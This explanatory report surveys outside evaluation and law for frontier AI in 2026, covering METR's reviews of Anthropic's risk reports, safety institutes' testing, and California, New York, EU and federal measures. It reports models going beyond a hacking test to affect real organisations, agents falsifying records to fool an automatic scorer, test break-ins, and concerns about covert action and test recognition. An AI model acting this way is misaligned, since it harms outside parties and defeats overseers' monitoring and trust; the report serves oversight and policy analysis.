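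The two predictions about High ratings came true quickly, but OpenAI assigned the rating itself, as a precaution, under a definition it had rewritten in April 2025. OpenAI was also predicting its own decision. Bengio's prediction came true only in part, because the agents were trying to fool software rather than people and wrote openly about doing so in their reasoning.

Marcus gave a probability and a deadline, so his forecast is easier to check than most, although he did not define "major". Amodei's forecast will be almost impossible to score because he said only what could happen, as he can fairly point out if nothing has happened by March.

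Forecasts have often underestimated what models would be able to do, as with Astra's unwritten reasoning, but have sometimes overestimated what people would do with them. In the laboratory trial, most forecasters expected chatbots to help novices far more than they did.

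## Outside review and law

Much of the evidence about dangerous models comes from the companies that make them, though outsiders check some of it. Government institutes and private specialists test models, and a few reviewers read a developer's full written argument that its models are safe. Nearly all of this work depends on the developer's permission, because the law requires little outside checking.

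### Who tests the models

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measure how dangerous a model's abilities are, often with its safeguards off. These tests can cause harm. In one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident in August 2026 and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

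Private evaluators often have limited access. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a quick test of Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved for METR, so the tasks could not set an upper limit on its ability. METR had the same problem with o1-preview in 2024. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on information from Anthropic.

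Outside tests can change a release, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a test of a model's abilities does not show whether staff monitor it properly or whether the company would notice if it misbehaved. To check this, reviewers need to see how the company works. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company explains why it thinks its models will not cause a catastrophe.

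### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Anthropic published its second regular risk report in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case about misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend, from eight claims. The main ones are:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
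- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in some situations is also unlikely to do much harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would have a fair chance of stopping it.

Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer challenge one claim at a time. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. The models might act covertly better than it believed, recognise tests more often than it believed, or change suddenly in ability as they grow.

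*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights other failures that Anthropic disclosed. The company had exposed chains of thought to grading during training, as OpenAI had, and in one case had let unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without monitoring. These admissions make Anthropic's report more credible, but they also show that safeguards can be missing for months while a company believes they are working.

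### What METR made of it

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* came out on October 20. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

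The reason for a low risk rating matters because models become more capable. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims (a 10% chance), to be able to act on them unnoticed (2%) and to get past the remaining safeguards (50%). The overall risk is 0.1%. If a stronger successor has a 40% chance of being able to act unnoticed and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. A rating that was correct in July could therefore be wrong a few models later, even if the company's conduct had not worsened.

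Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove any passage or veto the whole review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

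In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

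A third review, published on November 5, drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

This time the public could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its overall conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could increase the risk under review, but the redactions mean outsiders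 have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

In its public report, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public description was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to a doubling.

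### Evaluators inside the company

METR staff were working at Anthropic by the time of the November review. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

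Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement could not work, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

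In its reviews, METR published the survey error and called Anthropic's central argument inadequate, which weakens the charge that it simply approves what the company does. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can demand documents and impose penalties, while METR can only publish its disagreement, under terms Anthropic has agreed to.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three break-ins by its models. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outside specialists can also cause failures. All four break-ins happened in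 tests built by the same outside partner, whose supposedly closed environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection to talk of auditing. An auditor compares a company's claims with an agreed standard, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the usual tests. If evaluators rely on private evidence, other researchers cannot criticise or improve their methods. This is a stronger objection to certifying a model as safe than to checking plain facts, such as whether monitoring was switched on during a test.

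### The laws in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit.

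Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers:

- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its parameters
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

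The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but the agents that falsified records were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The law therefore did not require a report of the attack, even though it is meant to give early warning of catastrophes and this was the clearest warning so far.

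New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definitions closely follow California's, so the threshold for reporting an incident is similar, but developers have only 72 hours to do so. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

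A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the EU's requirements. Under the code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and that category seems much closer to what happened in July. But the Act governs models placed on the European market. Most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI never released, so a duty to report probably would not have applied to it.

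CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. This approach is attractive because it lets the state enforce a company's promises, but the company writes those promises and has a reason to promise less if it expects fines for breaking them. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accuses Anthropic of writing a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

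### What companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general) with President Trump. Their pledges included working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies are to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

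Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system could still be useful, because many of that summer's break-ins had similar causes and one company's warning might have led another to check its own tests.

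The record of such promises is mixed. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and six were at work by mid-October. But Calvin points out that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had also revised its earlier promise about ASL-4 before it took effect.

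Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a Mythos model, supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and filtering biology requests strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Anthropic chose them as it went along, which is different from keeping a commitment. In this small set of cases, companies have kept specific promises due within weeks more reliably than promises to stop something valuable at an unknown future date, though the latter matter most in an emergency.

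### Bills before Congress

The first major federal draft of 2026, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's voluntary federal testing programme and its three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

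In July, members of both parties introduced the draft's core provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill combined independent audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, and placed heavier duties on larger developers. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill, and there were two other bills alongside it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

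| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | State officials, using companies' reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Large developers | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | New state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
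| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies | Form safety teams, hire auditors | Auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call | Ten companies, six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | No common inspector | No legal penalty |
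| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Advanced developers | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced developers | Get approval before release | Independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced developers | Meet federal safety standards before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block a model, and developers are liable for its unintended actions against others |

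Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one that covers the pace of development, since CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. It is also the only one backed by members of both parties, though only one is a Republican.

The SAFE AI Act would also come closest to covering failures like the one in July. Requiring a licence to release a model does not stop the model from breaking out before anyone has applied for the licence. Testing models before internal use would start earlier, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so the government's evaluators would also have to examine how companies run their tests.

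Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. In the 18 months to December 2026, OpenAI went from having rated no model High under its new framework to releasing one that it rates Critical.

### Cost and capture

Opponents of regulation argue that compliance costs will slow useful work and favour companies with large legal departments. Direct costs look manageable for the companies these laws cover. Even a laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost about 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. A licence that delays a release for months could cost far more. Some penalties, however, may be too small to deter violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that company's revenue and a much smaller share for the largest developers, while the EU's maximum fine rises with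 a company's revenue.

Exempting small developers spares them paperwork but does not stop large ones from shaping the rules. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's reading, appeared to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. Large companies also have knowledge that legislators need, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. Publishing the companies' proposals and giving inspection powers to people they do not pay would limit their influence on the rules while still letting legislators draw on their knowledge.

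### Too few evaluators

All six companies in the accord need auditors by the end of December, and few organisations can do the work. If each company used a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, together they would need 36 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies. Many of the people with that knowledge already work for the companies.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) assessed a proposal to require testing before release and warned that the requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The proposal relied on private assessors, whose industry would have to grow from scratch. The institute suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

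That argument is persuasive for a small number of very capable models. Private verifiers could specialise and compete, but if companies choose and pay them, a verifier that asks fewer questions may win more business. A government body avoids this conflict, provided that it can pay enough to hire experts and that political leaders do not interfere with its findings. Until a large enough one exists, private evaluators are better than none.

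### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to supply less can break American antitrust law, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement of that kind. On September 18, 2026, six days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

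Antitrust law may be an obstacle to some safety measures but not others. Companies can monitor their own tests or pause their own training without any agreement with a rival. Agreeing with rivals on how fast to train is legally much riskier, and companies say they cannot take that step alone. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use an exemption for safety talks as cover for deals on prices or customers, while regulators could use guidance to specify which information companies may share.

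This objection applies much more to private agreements than to laws. If Congress limited the pace of development, each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its competitors.

### Rules that age

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both identify dangerous models partly by the amount of computing used to train them. Small reasoning models can now outperform much larger ones, so a fixed threshold will miss a larger number of capable models each year, although it still covers the large developers that build the strongest ones.

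Rules about conduct, such as duties to monitor agents and report break-ins, should stay relevant longer than rules that depend on a model's size or design. Incident rules could also set a lower threshold than death or a billion dollars of damage. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four break-ins and the website intrusions that OpenAI disclosed in September.
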